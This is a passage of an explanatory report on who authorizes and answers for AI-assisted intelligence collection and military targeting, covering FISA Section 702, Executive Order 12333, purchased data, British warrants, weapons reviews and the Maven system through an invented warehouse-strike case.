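# Who Authorizes AI in Intelligence Collection and Targeting, and Who Answers for It

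## What an authorization chain is and where AI enters it

Before an intelligence agency may listen to someone's calls, or a military pilot may bomb a building, a series of officials must approve, and each approval normally leaves a document. An authorization chain is the sequence of permissions, each from a named office, that makes one act of collection or targeting lawful within the state. The warrants, logs, signatures and memos it produces are attribution records, which tie the act to the person or office that approved it. Officials keep them largely for accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, an inspector general or a superior officer.

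AI has entered authorization chains mostly as decision-support systems, software that ranks, flags or recommends while a human formally decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform from Palantir that brings intelligence together and helps staffs find targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

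### One phone number, from statute to target list

The following case is invented but follows the steps of US procedure. In April 2026 US soldiers capture a phone from an armed group that the United States is fighting abroad. One contact, saved only as "store", is a foreign number registered with an American company's calling service. An analyst wants to listen to calls on that number.

The legal permission already exists under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The section allows surveillance "without individual court orders for each target", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification naming the categories of foreign intelligence that agencies may collect for up to a year. They attach rules for choosing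 targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and rules and writes an opinion. The "store" number falls under the certification the court approved in March 2026. Congress let the statute lapse on June 12, but collection continues under that certification, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court's permission covers a category, here counterterrorism, so no judge has to approve the number itself.

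That approval happens inside the National Security Agency (NSA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out the steps in a booklet, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The analyst must show that the person using the number is a foreigner, is reasonably likely to be abroad, and probably communicates intelligence on a certified topic. Three trained analysts review the proposal. The company then hands over the calls under a government directive, which it may contest in court. Justice Department lawyers later review the record of the targeting decision.

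Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, puts the NSA's compliance with the targeting rules at 99.82 percent or better from 2021 through 2024. That figure is based on the government's own assessments, and it measures whether analysts followed the rules, not whether anyone understood the calls correctly.

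Once the calls are stored, the analyst runs queries, which are searches of communications the agency has already collected. Suppose one of the callers is a cousin in Ohio. The cousin is a US person (mainly a citizen or permanent resident), so an NSA analyst needs clearance from the agency's lawyers and its compliance office before searching the calls by the cousin's number. The analyst eventually writes in a report that the man who answers "store" runs a warehouse outside a certain town, and that trucks bring rocket parts there at night. The report identifies the cousin only as "named U.S. person #1".

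From here, different people act under different rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out US doctrine for choosing targets. An officer on a military staff makes a target nomination, a proposal that a person or place go on a list for attack, and opens an electronic target folder for the intelligence, planning material and legal information. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, a folder is incomplete under the manual without at least minimal entries on collateral damage and on intelligence gain and loss. In this case, bombing the warehouse would lose intelligence because it would end the phone calls.

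Once the folder passes quality checks, the warehouse becomes a candidate target, and intelligence agencies may vet it by checking that the information behind the nomination is accurate. The Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets that the commander thinks carry a high risk of mischaracterization or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would strain the agencies. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike. Vetting is meant to clarify uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", so the offices that supplied the facts take no part in the decision.

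A validation board then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may shoot). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If the warehouse passes, it goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some limit applies. A subordinate command requests it for a particular period, planners merge the requests into one ranked draft list, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the list. Targets that turn up at short notice go through a faster procedure, usually within the current 24 hours.

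The court's opinion covers a category of intelligence, the NSA's record covers a phone number, and the folder covers a building, but nobody in the example signed for the inference from a voice on the phone to that particular building. An investigator who wanted to check that inference would have to combine records from several offices.

### The duties in the law of armed conflict

An attack that has domestic permission must also comply with the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, which places three duties on those who plan or decide on attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists all three as requirements for each attack. Distinction means telling civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and aiming only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete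 and direct military advantage. Precautions are the steps that planners must take beforehand. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) quotes the 1977 treaty rule that they must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is not civilian. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, so the legal test depends partly on the time and information available. For the warehouse, someone has to ask whether it still holds rocket parts, who sleeps upstairs, and whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare them. Allies agree on these duties more than on how they fit together. When NATO (2016) wrote its targeting doctrine, the United States entered a reservation insisting that the duty to minimize collateral damage comes from proportionality and not from distinction.

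### Where AI enters

AI enters first at the search. Say the NSA holds six months of calls to "store" in a dialect that few of its analysts speak. A speech model transcribes and translates them, and a classifier flags those that sound like deliveries. An analyst who could once have sampled fifty calls can now search them all, but what she reads depends partly on a threshold that somebody else set. If the model garbles the call in which the man says the trucks have stopped coming, she never reads it, and a log of her search terms will not show the omission. AI is also used to supervise searches. The NSA combines machine learning with human review to audit queries, and the Oversight Board's staff linked privacy risks to a "filter function" that the FBI formerly used in its search system.

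The next step is fusion, which combines reports from many sources into one picture, often with a score attached. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. In the example, the software merges the phone calls, a satellite image of trucks and a five-year-old facility record that lists no residents. An officer working with separate systems would have had to open the old record and might have noticed its date. Woodcock and Dorsey call this kind of delay friction and defend it because it leaves room for verification, doubt and legal assessment. They see the same process in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reporting has linked to stale database entries. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) includes data fusion among the decisions that matter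 most ethically and operationally. Its concern there is agentic AI, software that carries out several steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one.

The last and most serious of the three entry points is the nomination itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes software that processes intelligence, which takes over analytical work, from software that recommends targets, which may let people offload the decision about who might live or die. The person who signs still decides, but she is now asked whether to approve a strike on a particular warehouse rather than what in the town, if anything, to attack. That framing invites a different kind of thinking. People also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

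Speed makes this worse. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first figure is about one target every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to consider each target, since large staffs work in parallel and planners prepare many targets long before a war, but the pace suggests that optional checks will come under pressure. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs already thought that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies.

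Defenders of these systems reply that tired people with paper maps also bomb the wrong building, and that software may do so less often. Woodcock and Dorsey answer that this is the wrong comparison, because people and software produce the result together. That seems right, but they offer no measurements of how often officers reject a machine's proposal, or how often they should. The records may not settle this either. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* makes this point about hiring software, where the log records that a human approved but not whether approving was the only practical option.

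### Cause, blame, liability and having to answer

If the bomb hits the warehouse and kills a family living upstairs, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean four different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of "responsibility" with a story about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, builds on it.

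The captain *caused* the wreck, because any adequate explanation of it must include his drinking. In the warehouse case, the causes include the speech model, the old facility record, the officer who gave approval, and the pilot.

Being *to blame* requires more. On Rubel and colleagues' account, a person must have had a duty in the matter, helped cause the outcome, and had the capacity to act responsibly, which includes access to the relevant facts. Access covers both what the person knew and what they could reasonably have found out. An officer who saw only a score may have a partial excuse, while the general who set the pace and could have asked how old the records were has less of one.

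*Legal liability* depends on what a particular rule says. A court convicts Hart's captain of criminal negligence, but his employer, who did not steer the ship, has to pay for the loss. A government might likewise compensate the family even if no court could convict anyone.

*Having to answer* is accountability in the sense given earlier. Rubel and colleagues equate it with moral responsibility, since they hold that a responsible person is one from whom others may fairly demand reasons. The explanations that institutions require don't always match moral responsibility. A commander may owe an inspector a full explanation and turn out to be blameless, while a contractor who tuned the software carelessly may owe the inspector nothing.

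Software can cause an outcome but cannot answer for it, because it has no reasons of its own to give and nothing to lose. The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar claim, that responsibility may be redistributed when a machine takes over a role but is never eliminated. Both statements concern who ought to answer, but whether anyone can actually be made to answer depends on the particular authorization chain.

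### Responsibility laundering

Responsibility laundering means using a record or procedure to make it look as if someone is properly responsible for a decision, when nobody who shaped it can be held accountable. The idea adapts "agency laundering," which Rubel and colleagues named after money laundering. In their simplest case, a department chair wants to abolish a field of study. She has the power to do it herself, but she appoints a committee whose vote she knows in advance, and when colleagues complain, she points to the committee.

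Applied to collection and targeting, the charge holds only if all of these are true:

1. An office had a duty over the decision.
2. That office brought in a system, a procedure or another person whose work partly caused the outcome.
3. It presented that work as neutral, reliable or independent.
4. The record therefore hides how far the office itself shaped the outcome.
5. When a body that can impose consequences asks for the real reasons, nobody who shaped the decision can be made to give them.

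The first four conditions follow Rubel and colleagues closely. The fifth is stricter than theirs, which requires only that the office itself fail to account for what happened.

In the warehouse example, a general orders the software's threshold set low, so that the list is full by six each morning, and tells the staff that the scores are reliable. The folder shows a captain's approval but not the order. When investigators arrive, the general says the captain decided, the captain says the score was high, and no one has the power to make the general explain the threshold. This is laundering, but it would not be if the order were on file under the general's name and an inspector general could require an explanation and recommend removal from command. The fifth condition would then fail, even if the threshold was reckless and the family still died. Rubel and colleagues allow for this with the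 example of a second chair, who also expects the committee to agree with her but appoints it because she believes in shared government. She only has to explain why she set up the committee, and she is able to do so.

Some things that look like laundering are therefore not laundering. A lost log is bad record-keeping unless it serves to hide who shaped the decision. Secrecy alone is not laundering either, since a general who explains the threshold in a closed hearing has still answered to someone with power, though outsiders may be unable to know it. Laundering does not require bad intent. Rubel and colleagues apply their concept to Facebook's automated advertising categories while leaving open that the company was merely negligent. Nor does the decision have to be wrong, since a command could launder its responsibility for a strike that hit the right target.

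## Finding the legal authority for the collection

An auditor of the warehouse strike would first ask what law let the NSA collect the phone call. The answer depends on where the agency got the call, whose phone it was targeting, and whether it ordered a company to help, tapped a line or bought the data. If an American company handed over the call inside the United States, the authority is Section 702. If the NSA picked up the same call from a cable abroad, the authority is Executive Order 12333, and no court was involved. If the government bought a history of the phone's movements from a data broker, no court was involved either, and the agencies wrote most of the rules themselves.

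The first attribution record to find is the one that ties the stored call to its source, because the rules on who may search the call, how long the agency may keep it and whom the agency may tell about it depend on the source.

### Section 702 and its yearly rules

For a call collected under Section 702, the permission consists of the yearly certification, the court's opinion on it, and the attached procedures for choosing targets (targeting), protecting Americans' information (minimization) and searching the collected data (querying). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) published redacted versions of the March 2025 opinion and procedures that September, so an outsider can read much of what governed a call collected that summer.

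Whether a certification authorizes a collection depends partly on the date. In 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to the legal definition of foreign intelligence, and the government asked the court to approve a matching certification. According to ODNI, the court refused in February 2025 and approved a version in April. Klein's testimony to a Senate committee, *Review and Reform* (2026), describes the approved certification as covering the production, distribution and financing of illicit opioids and cocaine. An analyst who selected a trafficker's account in March 2025 could not have relied on it.

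Klein, a former chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, defends the lack of a court order for each target. He argues that individual review makes sense for an American whom the government secretly accuses of being a foreign agent, but not for a foreigner overseas, who has no rights under the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches). He also points out that in 2023, 60 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief contained information that the NSA had reported from Section 702.

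### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has not been in force since June 2026, when all of Title VII of the surveillance act lapsed. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension that did not require a warrant for searches, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill also included an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, which the Senate majority leader had already ruled out. Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against renewal, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) recounts. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on June 5, a week before the lapse, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats.

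Collection continues because the transition rules Congress included in the 2008 law keep any order or directive already in force in effect until its own expiry date. The court issued its latest approval on March 17, 2026, which ends on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits, and the court continues to supervise. A company could refuse and argue that the repeal had freed it, but it would probably lose, because in 2008 the court held that directives issued under an expired predecessor law still bound the companies that had received them.

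Without a new law, the government will generally need an order for each target after that date, under Title I, the original 1978 part of the act. For the "store" number, an official would have to swear to the facts and get the Attorney General's approval. A judge would then need probable cause to believe that the man on the phone was a foreign power or its agent and was using that number. The court would be unlikely to do this for some 350,000 targets.

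By early December 2026, Congress had still not restored Section 702 of FISA. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director had asked it to do so in November. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Democratic majorities arrive. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants it done now, because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge next year. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, opposes passage without major reforms. As of November 18, negotiators on the defense bill had not decided whether to include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

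### Executive Order 12333

The lapse makes an older authority, Executive Order 12333, more important. President Reagan signed it in 1981, and later presidents amended it. The order assigns the intelligence agencies their work, which for the NSA means collecting, processing and analyzing signals intelligence. It governs most interception that the surveillance act does not cover, chiefly of foreigners' communications that the agency collects outside the United States.

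No judge approves the program, the category or the target. Each agency head issues procedures for handling information about Americans, and the Attorney General approves them. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the agency can use it inside the United States or against an American abroad only if the Attorney General finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

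The repeal of Title VII in June also removed Sections 703 and 704, which had required agencies to get a court order to target an American abroad. For new cases, the Attorney General's finding is now the main safeguard, as it was before 2008.

Some lawmakers want the president to go further. On June 6 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies list what intelligence they might lose because of the lapse and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would have a stronger legal basis abroad than at home, because the surveillance act makes itself and certain criminal statutes the exclusive means for "electronic surveillance," which it defines mainly by what happens inside the United States.

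Intercepts under Executive Order 12333 have no certification, so an auditor tracing one would look for the agency's procedures. For the NSA and other military agencies, the general procedures are in a 2016 Defense Department manual, which changed the definition of "collected" in a way that directly affects machine analysis. Under the department's 1982 rules, data acquired electronically counted as collected only after someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could hold a recording for years before it had legally collected anything. Under the 2016 manual, information is collected when the agency receives it. The safeguards therefore apply earlier, but transcribing or translating a call no longer triggers them.

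### Data bought from brokers

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. The case concerned compelled disclosure, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for location data it bought. A 1986 statute generally bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it does not bind a broker who got similar information from a weather app.

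Under the agencies' own definition in the 2016 manual, information is publicly available if the public can buy it, and agencies have the most freedom with publicly available information. A 2022 report by an advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified the next year, recommended that agencies catalog the commercial data they acquire, which implies that nobody had a full list. A common framework issued in 2024 directs agencies to document their purchases of sensitive data and apply extra safeguards, but it is a policy, which an agency head can change far more easily than Congress can change a statute.

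The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but it never became law. In a November 2026 statement published with Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute called it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew Section 702 without banning such purchases.

Purchases of location data matter for AI because the raw data is nearly useless to a human reader. Several million timestamped coordinates become intelligence when software works out which phones spend every night at a warehouse. Those phones could belong to the guards or equally to a family living upstairs. Whoever approved the purchase approved buying the coordinates, perhaps without knowing that someone would later use them to determine who lived where.

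### Whether a search needs its own permission

Suppose the analyst searches the stored calls using the Ohio cousin's number. That search may be a new act that needs its own permission, or the government may only be looking in its own files. *United States v. Hasbajrami* is the main case on that question, and the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the case's long history.

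Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only later that some of its evidence came from information it had obtained under Section 702. The judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to suppress the evidence, so he pleaded guilty again and appealed.

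The federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that agencies may collect an American's emails without a warrant when they are lawfully targeting the foreigner at the other end. It treated a later search of the collected messages for the American as a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable. The court compared this to a phone lawfully seized during an arrest, which police still need a warrant to search. It also worried that the program would start to resemble a dragnet if any domestic agency could search a vast store of messages on demand, with no reason to suspect the person it was looking up.

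The appeals court sent the case back, and in an opinion released in early 2025 the trial judge went further, holding that a search using an American's name or identifier presumptively needs a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which required it to show a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a high probability that getting a warrant would hinder urgent work. The judge accepted the purpose but not the urgency, since agents had run the searches over many months with no fast-moving threat. The judge still allowed the evidence because agents in 2011 had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. In March 2026 the case was before the appeals court for the second time.

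The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, by contrast, held in 2024 that these searches need no warrant. Even after an affirmance in New York, the surveillance court could go on approving the same procedures, while trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude the evidence. The ruling would have force only when the government prosecutes someone, because people it watches or bombs without prosecuting them never get a hearing on whether to exclude the evidence.

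Klein gives the fullest case against a warrant. He argues that the database belongs to the government, unlike an arrested person's phone. He adds that an analyst could lawfully have read the email on the day it arrived, so it would be odd for the sender to regain privacy in it afterwards. The trial judge had rejected this argument by comparing the email to a suspect's privileged letters to a lawyer, which investigators do not gain the right to read just because a separate government team has looked at them. Klein replies that the separate team exists to keep the letters from investigators, while the first analyst and the later searcher have the same aim.

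His stronger argument is the practical one, that a warrant rule could block the search that might supply probable cause. Before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, the FBI already held emails between the gunman, Nidal Hasan, and the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. A commission later found that investigators had erred in not searching the database for al-Awlaki's replies, but they may not have had probable cause for a warrant at that stage. The workload objection is weaker, because FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, about 20 a day.

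Klein's legal argument also depends on the word "could". An analyst could have reviewed any given call, but with hundreds of thousands of targets, nobody has reviewed most of their calls. His point holds for an email that an officer opened in 2011 and a colleague found again a month later, but it is less convincing for a recording that nobody has played.

Even if Hasbajrami's side won completely, the man who answers "store" would not benefit, because he is a foreigner abroad and every warrant proposal before Congress protects only US persons.

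### Two approvals in Britain

Britain requires a warrant at a point where American law does not. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister may issue the warrant first, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide whether to approve it. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which test whether an official's decision was lawful and reasonable, and so has some room to defer to the minister.

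Bulk interception warrants, which cover the communications of large numbers of people overseas, also need both approvals. A bulk warrant lists operational purposes, and staff may select material for examination only for those purposes, but a judge does not consider each foreign target. The rule is tighter for someone known to be in the British Isles. If the cousin lived in Leeds, a British analyst who wanted to retrieve his side of the stored calls by searching for his number would need a further warrant, again from a minister and a judge. The New York judge read the American constitution as requiring something close to this.

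In 2024 Britain loosened its rules for bulk personal datasets, which are electronic files about many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. The 2016 act required a minister and a judge to approve these as well, but the 2024 amendment created a lighter regime for those in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials weigh factors such as whether the people made the data public themselves and how widely it is already known. Typical examples are news articles, academic papers and public records. A judge, without a minister, approves a category of such data for up to a year, and the agency can then add datasets within that category without returning to the judge.

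Training AI was one reason for the change. The agencies complained that they had to follow the full warrant procedure to train machine-learning models on material that any company or university could download. David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords who reviewed the proposal in 2023, supported a lighter regime. Civil liberties groups objected that people keep a privacy interest in what they have published, especially once an agency gathers it in bulk.

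Both sides argued mostly about the data. The authorization covers keeping and examining a dataset, and the act has no separate authorization for a model that an agency trains on it. If the authorization for the data expired, the agency could apparently keep using the model.

### Software that uses no search term

The law places some limits on searching collected data for information about a particular person, despite the common complaint that it regulates gathering data and leaves later machine analysis almost unregulated. The American court must also approve the querying procedures, and Britain requires a warrant for some searches. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It described bulk interception as a process that intrudes more on privacy at each step, from interception through automated selection to an analyst's reading,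 and it required safeguards throughout.

The complaint is much closer to the truth when software works without a name or number. Neither Section 702 nor Executive Order 12333 mentions AI. The statute defined a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or concerning US persons. The classifier in the warehouse case scans six months of calls and flags those that seem to be about deliveries. It would flag the cousin's calls if he talks about trucks, even though nobody has typed in his number. A judge following *Hasbajrami* would look for a search term tied to an American and might find none.

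General limits still apply afterwards. An agency has to mask the cousin's name in most reports, whether a person or a program found the call. For the foreigner, the law requires little more than a valid foreign intelligence purpose for transcription, translation and scoring. Any check on whether the model works well on his dialect would come from the agency's internal policy.

The March 2026 opinion that keeps Section 702 running may have narrowed the gap. It dealt with filter tools, which sort through information an agency already holds. According to The American Prospect (2026), which cites government talking points obtained by the *New York Times*, the court ordered agencies to rebuild the tools to comply with the query rules for Americans' information. If the court reasoned that sorting by software amounts to a search, its reasoning might also apply to a classifier. If it objected only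 to a button that picked out Americans, the ruling would not affect the delivery calls.

In a letter to fellow senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that a classified FISA Court opinion describes "serious abuses" of Section 702, four months after Klein had testified that there was no documented case of intentional abuse. Both may be right, since an abuse need not be intentional, but only people with clearances can compare the claims. The law gave the government 180 days to complete a declassification review and publish the opinion. In late September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline had passed almost two weeks earlier. On November 24 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued to obtain the opinion.

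## Approving the AI system: policy, legal review and contract

The law on collection determines whose calls the NSA may store, but not whether the classifier that flagged the delivery calls was good enough to use or who had to decide that. Officials approve such a tool once, and analysts then rely on it for thousands of searches, so a mistake in the approval gets repeated without anyone breaking a rule.

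Several people review or approve a piece of US military software, each for a different purpose. A decision authority, the senior official over the purchase, approves the program and accepts its risks. A security official who judges the risk of hacking or leaks acceptable signs an authorization to operate. Testers report how the software performed. A lawyer reviews it if it counts as a weapon, and a contracting officer signs the agreement with the company. Even if they all do their jobs properly, the analyst could still receive a model that nobody has tested on the dialect the analyst works with.

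### The rules in force in December 2026

Until June 2026, one document dealt directly with that gap. In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and the White House published a framework alongside it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* describes the framework's three parts: prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. For a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the purpose, the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data. It also had to test the system under realistic conditions and get an independent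 evaluation. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement, but only in writing. Software that nominates buildings for attack would probably have counted as high-impact.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On any natural reading, that guidance includes the framework. The administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" that slowed adoption. Trump gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and he ordered a classified annex. The deadline passed in early September, and no public replacement seems to have appeared by early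 December. Outsiders therefore cannot say what an agency must now document before it starts using a targeting tool.

The spy agencies also have their own directive, Intelligence Community Directive 505, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2025. It makes chief AI officers responsible for overseeing the AI their agencies use. Trump's memorandum does not name it. If the directive counts as guidance associated with NSM-25, it is no longer in force; otherwise, the agencies still have to revise it to match the new policy.

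Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gives the clearest list of who must sign off. The current public version dates from January 2023 and covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon generally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Developers must show that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and the weapon needs a legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need.

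The directive bans no type of weapon, though Lawfare says people inside and outside the Pentagon often get this wrong. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. This may be partly because the directive exempts many systems, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. In the warehouse case, software that proposes the building and leaves the choice to a captain is therefore exempt from the senior review.

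Trump's memorandum also ordered a rewrite of the directive, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text still appears to be the only public version. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if a quick revision cut testing or human judgment. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would instead extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences target development.

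EPIC reads the June memorandum as removing concrete protections, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as one of two June directives that were more cautious than the administration's earlier policy. Trump did tell commanders and agency heads that they remain "responsible and accountable" for civil liberties at every level of command, and he ordered common testing methods. But on documentation, EPIC's reading is better supported so far, because the old framework specified which documents an official had to produce and the public text of the new memorandum does not.

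The Pentagon has fallen behind schedule on the responsible AI plan it adopted in 2022. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished by April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The Pentagon had aimed to finish 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025. The division that coordinates the work had filled three of its 10 posts. The auditors also found that officials counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether the plan was working.

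### Weapons reviews and whether software needs one

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting victims of armed conflict, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually do this weapons review, looking at the weapon's expected use and, for instance, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. The treaty does not require states to publish the result, and few are known to have a formal review procedure.

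The United States, Israel, India and Iran are among the states that have not ratified the protocol. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted, but generally treats these reviews as its own policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty to review arguably binds every state, since a state that may not use an illegal weapon has to find out whether a new one is illegal. States outside the protocol can accept that they have to find out and still say they may choose how. For an investigator, this means that an American official who skipped a review would have broken a Pentagon rule but not a treaty.

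For a bomb, nobody doubts that a review is due. For the software that suggested where to drop it, lawyers disagree.

Those who think no review is needed start from the treaty's wording. They argue that a decision-support system injures nobody, and that armies have never submitted maps, radios or spreadsheets for weapons review. Lawyers have already reviewed the bomb, and the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on the people who plan and decide on the attack, whose legal advisers examine particular strikes. Opponents of review also worry about the workload. Maven supports work other than targeting as well, and its software changes constantly, so reviewing every release could overwhelm a small legal office and get it into the habit of approving releases quickly.

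The argument for a review is that Article 36 covers any "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and the drafters would not have added that phrase if they meant only weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued along these lines that Article 36 covers some decision-support systems. If software regularly mistakes apartment buildings for depots, and a command builds its daily target list from the output, using the software as intended could lead to unlawful attacks. A lawyer advising on one strike sees only that strike's folder and cannot notice the pattern. The US Air Force set a partial precedent in 2011, when it began requiring legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, though those tools cause damage directly and a target list does not.

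The second argument seems stronger for software that nominates targets than for the transcription model, which is a long way from the attack and has many other uses. A sensible rule would depend on what the software does, so lawyers would review the nominating feature and review it again when it changed substantially. The review would still only be as good as the testing behind it. A lawyer would have helped the family above the warehouse by asking how the system performs on five-year-old facility records, but not by merely confirming that a human makes the final decision.

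### Maven from pilot to permanent program

Maven shows how far a system can move from what officials first approved. In April 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the memo that created the project. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its job as using computer vision to sort drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts. The Palantir product that grew out of the project came to combine radar, satellite images and intercepted communications, suggest which unit should strike and with what, and produce new target lists from damage reports. In late 2024 Anthropic's language model Claude was added. Commanders could then ask for lists by type of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, and have the software rank them.

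Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a "program of record" in a memo dated March 9, 2026, which Reuters reported on March 20. This status gives a system long-term funding and an office to manage it. Feinberg moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir. The chief digital and AI office also includes the division with seven empty posts.

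Feinberg's memo covered money, management and wider use across the services. A program of record is a budget and management category. It does not certify that the target rankings are accurate, approve any target or freeze the software. Three days before Feinberg signed the memo making the system permanent, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products, including the system's language model, within 180 days. An auditor who wants to know what produced a nomination on a given day needs the software's release history as well as the memo.

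The Pentagon has apparently published no document showing when Maven went from analyzing video to recommending targets. Each added function may have had proper approval. If so, many people approved small changes, and it is hard to name anyone who approved the combined result.

### The software purchasing route

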